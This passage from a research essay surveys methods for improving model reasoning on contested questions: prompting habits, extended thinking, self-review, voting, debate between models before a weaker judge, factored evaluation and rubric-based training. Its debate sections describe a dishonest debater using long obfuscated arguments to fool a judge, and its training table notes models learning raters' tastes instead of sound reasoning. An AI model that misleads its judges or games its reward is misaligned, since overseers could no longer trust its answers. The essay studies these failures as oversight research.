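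In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the promising prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining all the habits borrowed from human research improved the score by 0.009, which was not a reliable gain. Base rates and step-by-step reasoning had each improved it by 0.011 alone but had no effect together, which suggests the earlier gains were partly noise. A more elaborate prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, worsened the score by 0.023.

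No prompt in the main analyses reliably improved on just asking for a probability. Because the control included that request, the experiment can't show whether stating a probability helps. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might make better use of the same instructions. Forecasting questions give the model no argument to assess, so habits such as stating the strongest objection could be more useful on conceptual questions.

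### Does thinking longer improve judgement?

Researchers have tested longer reasoning far more than the other habits. An early paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), used puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Chain of thought helped models avoid the tempting wrong answer, but ChatGPT models still solved most of the puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined a review of published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Asking for a chain of thought helped a lot in mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On the general knowledge exam MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

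The most direct evidence on conceptual questions comes from LMCA. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared models with their "thinking" mode on and off. Six of the comparisons each tested a single model both ways. The table shows the weighted pairwise ranking error, where lower is better.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
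| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.135 | 0.146 |

All six differences were smaller than their margins of error, which were about 0.02, and they averaged zero. Four more comparisons between pairs of related models, such as the Qwen3 models trained with and without long reasoning, also gave small differences in both directions.

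However, even the runs without thinking included written reasoning, because the prompt ended by asking the model to think step by step. The experiment therefore compared less reasoning with more. Cooper and colleagues believe that longer reasoning can help, and guess that it didn't here because training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over.

The small 2026 trial in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* instead compared ratings given after a full chain of thought with almost immediate ones. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.8's error by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501, but Qwen 3.6-27B's by only 8%. Extra averaging can't explain Claude's improvement, because the researchers averaged eight of its quick ratings but only three of its reasoned ones. They give no margins of error.

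These results are compatible. A short written analysis may provide most of the benefit, so the thinking mode adds little. Alternatively, Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned to reason about arguments in a way that the 2025 models had not. Comparing one model's immediate ratings with its ratings after a short analysis and after full thinking would help distinguish these explanations. Claude Fable 5's gain from higher reasoning effort on research proposals fits the second explanation, but most other models in that test showed no consistent gain.

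Studies also differ on how thinking helps when it does. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks needing extended reasoning, thinking models often succeeded by recovering from a failure partway through. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated Qwen3 models' chance of success after each step of a response. With thinking on, the share of responses that looked likely to succeed throughout rose from 24% to 61%, and recoveries partway through contributed little.

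### When more thinking makes answers worse

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they deliberate. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave six of these tasks to models, and chain of thought significantly lowered performance on three: learning statistical patterns without being told the rule, recognising images, and classifying items when the pattern has exceptions. Putting such a pattern into words may draw attention to a simple rule that doesn't fit.

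Extended thinking has had mixed results on tests of social and everyday reasoning. In *BrainBench* (2026), it helped models work out what a speaker meant, but sometimes led them away from a correct first answer on questions about simple physics. *PerSo* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5 models on real-world persuasion. Thinking raised the largest model's score from 41.0% to 48.75% on one kind of judgement but lowered it from 80.5% to 79.0% on identifying beliefs. The paper attributes this to people usually stating their beliefs openly, which leaves less to work out.

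Accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites one study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens, and another in which the best length became shorter as models improved. Hard questions can cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, so an experiment that changes the length is better evidence. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports one on questions about what other people know or believe, in which capping thinking tokens reduced the failures that came with long deliberation.

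The same paper found that models often looked at the answer options and then reasoned backwards to justify one. Making them reach a conclusion before matching it to an option helped. For a contested question, this suggests asking for an analysis before showing the model a list of positions or the user's own view.

An experiment in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives another reason to withhold the user's view. Researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B examples from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral situations, with a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". Most of the reasoning the model then wrote made no real difference to its answer. The model is very small, but the result shows that a model can produce moral reasoning for an answer that is already fixed.

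Too much thinking doesn't always reduce accuracy. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found limited evidence that thinking made Qwen3 models less accurate, although it made users wait. The amount of extra thinking in a subject also didn't significantly predict how much accuracy improved.

### Training a model towards fast or slow answers

*Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained models to favour either intuitive or deliberate answers. An expert wrote examples of ten mental shortcuts described by psychologists, and GPT-4o expanded these into 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer. For example, the intuitive answer to whether a fasting diet works cited celebrities who swear by it, while the deliberate answer stressed the need for scientific evidence. The researchers made the two answers about equally long so that models wouldn't simply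 learn to write more or less.

They then used preference training, which makes one answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Training toward the intuitive answers produced a "System 1" model, and training toward the deliberate ones produced a "System 2" model. The table shows Llama-3-8B's percentage accuracy under one of the two training methods they tried.

| Test | Original | System 1 | System 2 |
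|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

Training on deliberate answers improved arithmetic even though few of the training questions resemble arithmetic problems. The evidence that training on intuitive answers helps with common sense is weaker. The System 1 models improved on the original Llama by at most 1.4 points, and the System 2 model's large drop on StrategyQA almost disappeared under the other training method, where it scored 67.4%.

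The System 1 and System 2 labels also cover more than speed. Someone who trusts a diet because celebrities use it is reasoning badly as well as quickly. The training may mostly have taught the models a tone, since the System 2 models hedged more and the System 1 models committed to an answer sooner on common-sense questions. Ziabari and colleagues tested only two small models, on questions with answer keys. Their results give a good reason to match the reasoning style to the task, but no evidence about which style suits an ethical dispute.

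### Examples and self-review

Rated examples did not help with forecasting, but they may be more useful for judging arguments. Claude Opus 4 wrongly praised the weak Aunt Dahlia critique after little reasoning. Cooper and colleagues report that showing models examples can make them reason much more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures, though not all. They give no figures. In *TASTE*, rated examples of research proposals helped only some models.

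Asking a model to review its own draft is appealing because it needs no outside information. That is also its weakness, since the model may repeat the misreading that caused the mistake. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. On review, it corrects 6 of its 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of its 80 right ones, so its score falls to 78. In general,

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b,

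where a is the share of answers that were right at first, f is the share of wrong answers the review fixes, and b is the share of right answers it spoils. The better the first draft, the more selective the review has to be. At 80% accuracy, a model that fixes 30% of its errors gains only if it spoils fewer than 7.5% of its correct answers.

In the forecasting test, self-criticism changed the Brier score by −0.004, which was not a reliable difference. Herd's *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* summarises several later studies of reasoning models. One of them, *Double-Checker* (2025), found that these models often fail to criticise their own work informatively and repeat the same error. A modest amount of training on critiques, combined with a structured revision procedure, produced large gains on difficult mathematics.

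Structure can also help without further training. In *Socratic Self-Refine*, another 2025 study, the model turned each step of its solution into a question and checked the answer. This beat ordinary chain of thought and a looser form of self-revision on hard mathematics problems, even with GPT-5. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* solved some problems that a single attempt could not, but it needed up to millions of tokens per problem and a vote among the last few answers.

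These studies show that models can sometimes improve their own answers, but in mathematics a model can redo a calculation and compare the results. Telling Claude Opus 4 to "check your work" on the Aunt Dahlia critique might only have led it to repeat that the premise contains an "ought". A better instruction would be to restate exactly what each disputed premise asserts and then see whether the criticism still applies. That could reveal that the premise only reports a belief, and the prompt writer wouldn't need to know about the mistake in advance.

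### Thinking about one's own thinking

Deciding when to check a step, and when to stop checking, is part of metacognition, the monitoring and managing of one's own thinking. Herd argues that people have many metacognitive skills and that models have fewer and weaker ones. Someone working on a hard question may pause to ask which part to consider next, or estimate how much depends on a conclusion before accepting it. With practice these habits become automatic, so people rarely notice them or write them down. The text that models learn from would then contain many conclusions, fewer of the arguments behind them, and very little about how the writers organised their work.

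His main evidence is a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, which compared people thinking aloud with the reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent more time than the models on strategy and moved to abstract concepts sooner. As problems became less structured, the models narrowed their range of strategies when they should have widened it, and they often rechecked claims they had already verified. Conceptual questions are among the least structured, so models may handle them poorly.

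Herd also cites *AbstentionBench*, in which reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at recognising that a question had no answer or lacked necessary information. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its chain of thought and then answered confidently. Other researchers could partly predict whether an answer was correct by training simple classifiers on models' internal activity, but the classifiers transferred poorly between topics. This activity apparently contains some information about errors that the models don't fully use.

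If that is right, a prompt telling the model how to organise its thinking should help. Kargupta and colleagues prompted models with the kinds of thinking that had worked best on each problem. Some models improved substantially, but the prompts lowered performance almost as often as they raised it, especially in weaker models. They didn't test the prompts on DeepSeek R1, the strongest model in their study. Schoenegger and colleagues found that a prompt that only asked models to reflect on their thinking did little to improve forecasts.

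Herd accepts that only one study compares people and models directly. He expects the weaknesses to persist in newer models, but that is a guess. One commenter objected that better metacognition might make code more reliable while barely improving conversation, because training rewards models for pleasing the people they talk to. Herd agreed this was possible. The objection applies strongly to philosophy, where a reader may not be able to tell an answer that passed careful checking from one that only describes the checking.

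Herd also says a research assistant would need skills such as finding cruxes and stating the strongest version of an opposing argument. Both suggestions are plausible, but he offers no test of either.

### A prompt for a contested question

The following prompt combines the more promising habits for a question with both factual and moral parts. It leaves out the user's opinion, asks for one review, and tells the model to change its answer only for a specific reason.

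> Is it wrong to farm fish for food?
>
> 1. List two to four claims that would change your answer if they were false. Mark each as factual or moral.
> 2. For each factual claim, say how often similar claims about other animals have turned out to be true, then adjust for the evidence about fish.
> 3. Give a provisional answer and the best argument for it.
> 4. State the strongest objection an informed opponent would make, and name the premise it attacks.
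> 5. Suppose you later decide that your answer was wrong. What is the most likely reason?
> 6. Restate each disputed premise exactly and check that the objections apply to it. Change your answer only if you can name the error.
> 7. Write a final answer of at most 300 words. Give a probability for each factual claim, and say which moral claim matters most.

Base rates appear only in the second step because no record of past outcomes can settle how much a fish's pain matters. The probabilities in the last step let the user check whether the model's answers in separate conversations are coherent.

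The prompt contains no rated examples. If experts have rated other answers on animal ethics, a user could add a strong one and a weak one, preferably two that reach the same conclusion, so that the model doesn't learn to copy the verdict.

### Finding out whether each step is worth its cost

To test the prompt, an evaluator can compare the full version on many questions with six shorter versions that each leave out one thing: the cruxes, the base rates, the objection, the imagined failure, the review or the probabilities. One control should ask only for the final answer. A second should tell the model to reason for about as many tokens as it does with the full prompt, without saying how. If the second control does as well as the full prompt, the benefit comes from the extra computation and not from the steps.

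Graders should see only the final answers, in random order and with the same length limit. Otherwise they may reward an answer for having a section labelled "objection". When comparing the version without probabilities to the others, the evaluator would have to remove probabilities from the other answers too.

Small improvements need many questions. Suppose removing a step lowers an expert's score by 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, the evaluator needs about

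(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02² ≈ 441 questions.

Having experts grade nine answers to each question would be expensive. It would be cheaper to first adapt the prompt to rating critiques and test it on LMCA, which already has expert ratings. A step that fails this test could still help a model write its own arguments, but the evaluator would have a reason to spend the experts' time on other steps first.

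Testing several steps also increases the risk of a false success. If 37 prompts had no effect, about two would still pass a 5% test by chance. Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit this problem. With six steps, the evaluator sorts the six p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 2 × 0.05/6, and so on. The evaluator then accepts the result with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every result with a smaller p-value. Because a step can still pass by luck, the evaluator should then test the chosen steps on a second set of questions.

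Two steps can also be redundant with each other. Imagining a failure may reveal the same weakness as stating the strongest objection, so removing either step makes no difference, but removing both makes the answer worse. The evaluator should therefore test the prompt without both steps before deleting them.

The remaining decision depends on how many tokens each habit uses. If imagining a failure adds 250 tokens and improves the score by 0.002, those tokens might be more useful in a second attempt. A list of cruxes could be worth keeping even if it doesn't improve the score, because it shows readers which claim they would have to reject to disagree.

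## Combining several attempts, critiques and debates

A model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the user needs a way to combine them. In mathematics, the usual method is a form of voting called self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought and returns the most common final answer.

Voting can work even if most attempts are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer will nearly always get the most votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version of this. In their tests, voting over five answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from 81% to 99% on arithmetic. But if a model's most common answer is wrong, adding more attempts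 makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

Counting the verdicts of five essays on whether it is wrong to farm fish would discard their arguments and show only which verdict the model usually gives. The main alternatives to counting are to average the probabilities in the answers, choose the most typical answer, have a judge pick one, or merge the answers.

### Averaging probabilities

Suppose two attempts give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores (squared errors, where lower is better) are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The average forecast, 0.7, scores 0.09. The gain of 0.04 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts, since each is 0.2 from their average. In general, for forecasts pᵢ with average p̄ and an outcome o of 0 or 1,

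Mean of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + mean of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The gain is the same whatever the outcome. If the event had not happened, the mean score would have been 0.53 and the average forecast would have scored 0.49. The rule therefore also covers claims that nobody can check, such as "fish feel pain", provided they are either true or false. However, the gain is relative to a typical attempt. The forecast of 0.9 scored better than the average forecast, but nobody could have known in advance that it would.

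Averaging several attempts doesn't help if they all make the same error. If three attempts all give a probability of 0.9 and the event doesn't happen, each has a squared error of 0.81, and so does their average. Averaging can still help if the errors overlap only partly. If each attempt's error averages zero and has variance v, and the errors of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n attempts has an error variance of v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a correlation of 0.8, ten attempts remove only 18% of the variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than 20%. Ten answers by one model to the same prompt probably share much of their error.

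Averaging coherent answers can also produce an incoherent one. Suppose one attempt gives a probability of 0.8 that fish feel pain, 0.8 that farming them is wrong if they do, and 0.64 that they feel pain and farming them is wrong. Another gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04. In each attempt, the third number is the product of the first two, as conditional probability requires. But the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.34, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. To avoid this, the user can average the first and third numbers and derive the second from them, which gives 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68.

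### Choosing the most typical draft

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested a kind of voting for free text on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Their software converts each answer into a list of numbers, groups answers with similar meanings, and returns the most central answer in the largest group. On mathematics problems, where the software grouped only the final answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 29 points. On open-ended prompts, the gain was at most 0.30 points on a model judge's ten-point scale, and Ahmed and Elafifi treat differences below about 0.2 as noise.

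The method had little to choose from because nearly all of a model's 64 answers to a typical open-ended prompt fell into one group. A 7-billion-parameter model's answers were just as uniform, but a version of the smaller model without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) gave much more varied answers. Ahmed and Elafifi therefore attribute the uniformity to instruction tuning rather than model size. Sampling more randomly made answers more varied but lowered their quality by 0.64 points overall.

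Grouping answers by overall meaning may miss differences that matter in an argument. This software might well group the weak and strong critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument together, because their wording is so similar.

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) instead measures similarity by shared words and phrases. When a Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem, choosing the most typical one raised the success rate from 69.9% to 75.6%, while a model judge's picks succeeded 65.2% of the time. On mathematics, the most typical answer was right 78.0% of the time and the judge's pick 74.7%.

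Those tests, and a third on summaries, suit the method because their correct solutions tend to resemble each other, while good arguments often differ. If the objection in nine of ten attempts is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief contains an "ought", and the tenth identifies the real flaw in the other premise, choosing the most typical attempt would discard the only good one.

### Picking or merging with a judge

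When a model rarely writes a good draft, it can help to generate several and have a judge choose the best. If the model finds the real flaw in 10% of its attempts, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The judge still has to recognise the successful draft, and every extra draft gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Generating more drafts can make the final choice worse if the judge is poor. The untrained Qwen judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gave 29% of worthless model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more. Suppose it overrates worthless drafts at the same rate, independently for each, and gives the one good draft 0.8. It would then pick a worthless draft at least 29% of the time if there is one, and at least 95% of the time (1 − 0.71⁹) if there are nine. Ordinary drafts should be less misleading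 than those hand-picked critiques.

Merging could combine the best objection from one draft with the best reply from another, but *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier work in which merged answers were often copies of one of the drafts. Merging claim by claim can also produce a view that contradicts itself, as happened when Ann, Ben and Carla voted on experiments with pigs.

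When merging drafts improves the answer, the improvement may come from the model having another try at the question rather than from the drafts. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) describes a control for this on problems with answer keys. The model reads the problem and four drafts in one condition, only the drafts' final answers in another, and the problem alone in a third, where it makes a fresh attempt. If it does no better in the first condition than in the third, the drafts did not help.

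### Searching through partial reasoning

Choosing among finished drafts wastes computation if most of them went wrong at the first step. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early search method that evaluates reasoning before it is complete. The model suggests several next steps and rates how promising each one is, and the search continues only from the best.

One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player has to reach 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 might suggest starting with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates whether those numbers can reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings for each option, keeps the best five and repeats the process. In this example, the next steps could be 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.

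| Method, on 100 fairly hard games | Solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Vote over 100 chains of thought | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains of thought correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one option per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five options per step | 74% |

The search uses far more computation than one chain of thought, so comparing it with the single chain's 4% is unfair. But the search also did better than a perfect judge choosing among 100 chains. About 60% of the single chains had failed after the first step, and the search could drop many of these failed attempts early.

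GPT-4's ratings were useful because it could try a few sums, or see that the remaining numbers were too small. An outline of an essay on ethics can't be checked this way. For a creative-writing task, Yao and colleagues had the model compare short plans and vote for the most promising. If a model misjudges arguments, as Claude Opus 4 did with the weak Aunt Dahlia critique, the search will keep the mistaken argument and may drop the correct one before the model has developed it. With independent attempts, the correct argument would at least still be there for someone else to find.

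### Revising after another model's critique

A second model may catch a misreading that the first model would repeat when reviewing its own draft. But it can also report faults that aren't there, so the first model has to decide which criticisms to accept.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) calculates how accuracy changes over repeated rounds of revision. If each round, like a self-review, corrects a share f of the wrong answers and makes a share b of the right ones wrong, accuracy moves towards f / (f + b), wherever it started. If f is 0.3 and b is 0.1, that limit is 75%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a model that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Real critics' error rates will change between rounds, but the example shows why it is risky to tell a model to revise until nobody objects.

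The second model also has to differ from the first in some useful way. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared having copies of the same model revise their answers alone with having them read each other's answers first. On a set of hard exam questions, revising alone did at least as well for all three models tested.

### Models that talk to reach an answer

In multi-agent debate, one of two methods called "debate", several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds, and then a vote determines the final answer. Early studies found that this beat a single attempt. But three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers, and a vote among nine independent answers might do as well.

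Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this on 23 open-weight models. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Task | One attempt | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

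Only the last difference between debate and voting was statistically significant. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the models had to reread each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the size of an equally expensive vote. For K models and T rounds, if answers make up a share r of the tokens in a single attempt,

Equivalent number of votes = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

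With three models, three rounds and an r of 0.5, this is 9 + 6 = 15 votes, so voting among nine used fewer resources.

Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies of systems in which models communicate. The systems beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better, or did worse, than repeated sampling. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found debate and voting within a point of each other with the same token limit. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead on average. On questions with answer keys, debate seems to have little or no advantage over a vote that uses similar compute.

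Technical faults can distort these comparisons. In one test by Ferreira and colleagues, debate initially scored 1.84 points below voting. Some debates had grown too long for the models' context windows, leaving no room for a final answer. When the researchers reran those debates with more room, the gap narrowed to 0.06 points.

Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the lack of benefit. In their model of debate, each participant treats the others' answers as votes and shifts its belief towards them. This resembles drawing a ball from an urn with six red balls and four black ones, then putting it back with another of the same colour. The share of red may rise or fall, but on average it stays at 60%. Similarly, debate changes individual beliefs without making the right answer more likely on average.

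The urn is the wrong comparison if models respond to how good the others' reasons are, and not only to how many others gave an answer. Ferreira and colleagues found some sign of this, since models switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. However, voting produced as large a gain from the same number of answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the models receive the same evidence, their conversation can't add evidence about the answer. But the proof assumes an ideal reasoner who already knows everything that follows from the evidence. On a philosophical question, people and models usually lack the right argument rather than another fact, so the proof doesn't rule out a benefit from discussion.

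Since essays can't be tallied as votes, he recommends comparing a debate with several independent drafts plus one further call in which a model reads them all, using the same total number of tokens. In a related test, Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists, and judges checked the claims against reference articles. Among the claims the judges could verify, 54.6% were right after one attempt, 55.6% after debate, and 64.6% when the researchers pooled nine independent biographies. Pooling suits biographies because they are lists of facts, whereas an argument may depend on a step that appears in only one draft.

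### Two sides before a weaker judge

In the other kind of debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides which answer is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If so, a judge could supervise more knowledgeable models.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Much of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when judges could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat having them answer directly.

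More recent experiments have used claims that people already hold opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims, such as that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer.

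*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played either both debaters or a single adviser.

| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
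|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both experiments favour debate, but the single adviser was a weak comparison because it had to defend a wrong answer about half the time. In the COVID-19 study, when the adviser argued against judges who had been right, only 49% of those judges kept the right answer. Debate's advantage was clearest for people with mainstream views. Sceptics improved under both formats, and the difference between formats was not significant. In the second experiment, the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so becoming less sure of a false belief would have raised their score even if they had not learned which side was right.

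Model judges gave mixed results. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold a false belief. Forcing them to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies, a lone dissenter abandoned a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

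A single critique may provide nearly all the benefit of a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairs of models, mostly by exposing wrong solutions. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

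In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. This rule is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues say that whether it transfers to subjects without automatic checks has yet to be tested.

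All these experiments had answer keys, including the one on COVID-19, which used claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The experiments show that debate can help people with contested facts, but they don't show whether it helps with contested values.

### Arguments too long to refute

Debate can fail even if the honest side knows that its opponent's conclusion is false. Suppose the dishonest side presents an argument with 100 steps, each of which looks 99% certain. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. At least one step is probably wrong, but the honest side may not be able to find it. It can point out that long arguments usually contain a mistake, but it could say the same about a sound argument of the same length, so the judge can't tell the two apart. Debate researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and some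 have proposed new debate rules meant to reduce it.

In a debate about mathematics or programming, a judge with enough time can check every step, and each check ends with a calculation or a test. In ethics, checking a step often leads to another argument. For example, no observation can settle whether a being that can't reflect on its pain is harmed less by it, so the debaters have to argue about what harm is, and that argument contains further steps of the same kind. At some point the judge has to stop and go by impression, which favours whichever side writes better.

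A word can also change meaning between steps of an argument. For example, "suffer" might mean a reaction to injury in one step and a conscious experience in the next. Each step is true on one reading of the word, so a judge who checks the steps one at a time will miss the error.

Short debates hardly test for this. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words, which leaves little room for a 100-step argument.

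### Splitting a question into parts

Another approach is to divide a question until the judge can assess every part. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, described a version called factored evaluation in a talk on delegating open-ended thinking. His example was whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. A patient can't tell whether "no, the risks are too high" is a better answer than "yes, it pays for itself in ten years". But they can look up which risks the latest clinical trial mentions and check an expert's summary of it. The hope is that reliable answers to such small questions can support answers to slightly larger ones, and eventually to the original question.

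To test the method, Ought needed questions with known answers and experts who knew more than the judge. It created the experts by having people read a long article that the judge had not read. One article was about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One expert tried to answer honestly, while the other tried to write a wrong answer that would fool the judge.

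In the example from the talk, the judge must decide whether the ship could have worked. The judge asks for the best argument on one side and learns that a television programme built a boat from the material. The judge then asks how strong that argument is and whether the programme's makers thought the design would work at full size. Two quotations from the article settle the last question, since according to one of them the makers doubted it. The judge can then work back up from these answers to the original question without having read the article.

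The example shows how splitting can work, but the talk gave no success rates, so we can't conclude that splitting usually works. Stuhlmüller said that Ought still wanted to learn which questions, "if any", the method reliably worked for, and hoped for fairly conclusive evidence on limited sets of questions within about a year.

Splitting should work well when the mistake is in one place. The Aunt Dahlia argument splits into two questions: whether the first premise means that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and whether the second premise commits the speaker to her moral beliefs. A judge who answers both correctly will know which critique is right.

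Splitting a question into parts works less well when the difficulty lies in weighing the parts. A patient may know every risk and benefit of the surgery and still not know how much a small chance of damaged sight should count against years without glasses. Splitting the decision further only moves that weighing to another question. Questions that rest on an intuition are also hard to split. The raters who disagreed about the comparison between being born without legs and having them removed could not have settled it by splitting, because the comparison has no smaller parts to check.

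Small errors also add up. If an answer depends on 20 sub-questions and judges get each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, they get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Asking several judges each sub-question would help with careless mistakes, but not with a misleading way of dividing the question. For example, if nobody asks whether fish farms also kill wild fish for feed, the conclusion can still be wrong even when every sub-answer about the farmed fish is right.

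## Training models to deliberate better

Long prompts, searches and debates add computation to every answer. Training can instead change how the model answers by default, but it requires a score for each attempt, and contested questions have no answer key. Developers can score attempts in at least five other ways.

| Signal | What training rewards | What the model could learn instead |
|---|---|---|
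| Expert ratings | Answers that experts, or a judge trained on their ratings, score highly | The raters' tastes, or arguments too tangled for them to fault |
| Rubric scores | Meeting the criteria on a list | Mentioning everything on the list without weighing any of it |
| Coherence | Probabilities that fit together | Uninformative answers, or one mistake applied everywhere |
| Resolved forecasts | Probabilities close to what happened | Leaked outcomes, or habits that suit only short-range questions |
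| Distilled deliberation | Immediately giving the answer that slow reasoning reached | The slow method's mistakes, or verdicts without the reasons |

### From a rubric to an update

Rubric-based reinforcement learning works like training with verifiable rewards, except that a model judge scores answers against a list of criteria instead of an answer key. For the question of whether it is wrong to farm fish, a rubric might give 2 points for answering a serious objection and 1 point each for giving a relevant reason, separating facts from values, and saying what evidence would change the conclusion. One round of training has five steps.

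1. The model writes several answers to the question, here four.
2. The judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. A program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the total of 5. This is the answer's reward.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. The update makes the answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

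| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Standardised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reason | 0.2 | −1.34 |
| B | Reason, facts and values | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| C | Reason, objection | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| D | Reason, objection, facts and values | 0.8 | 1.34 |

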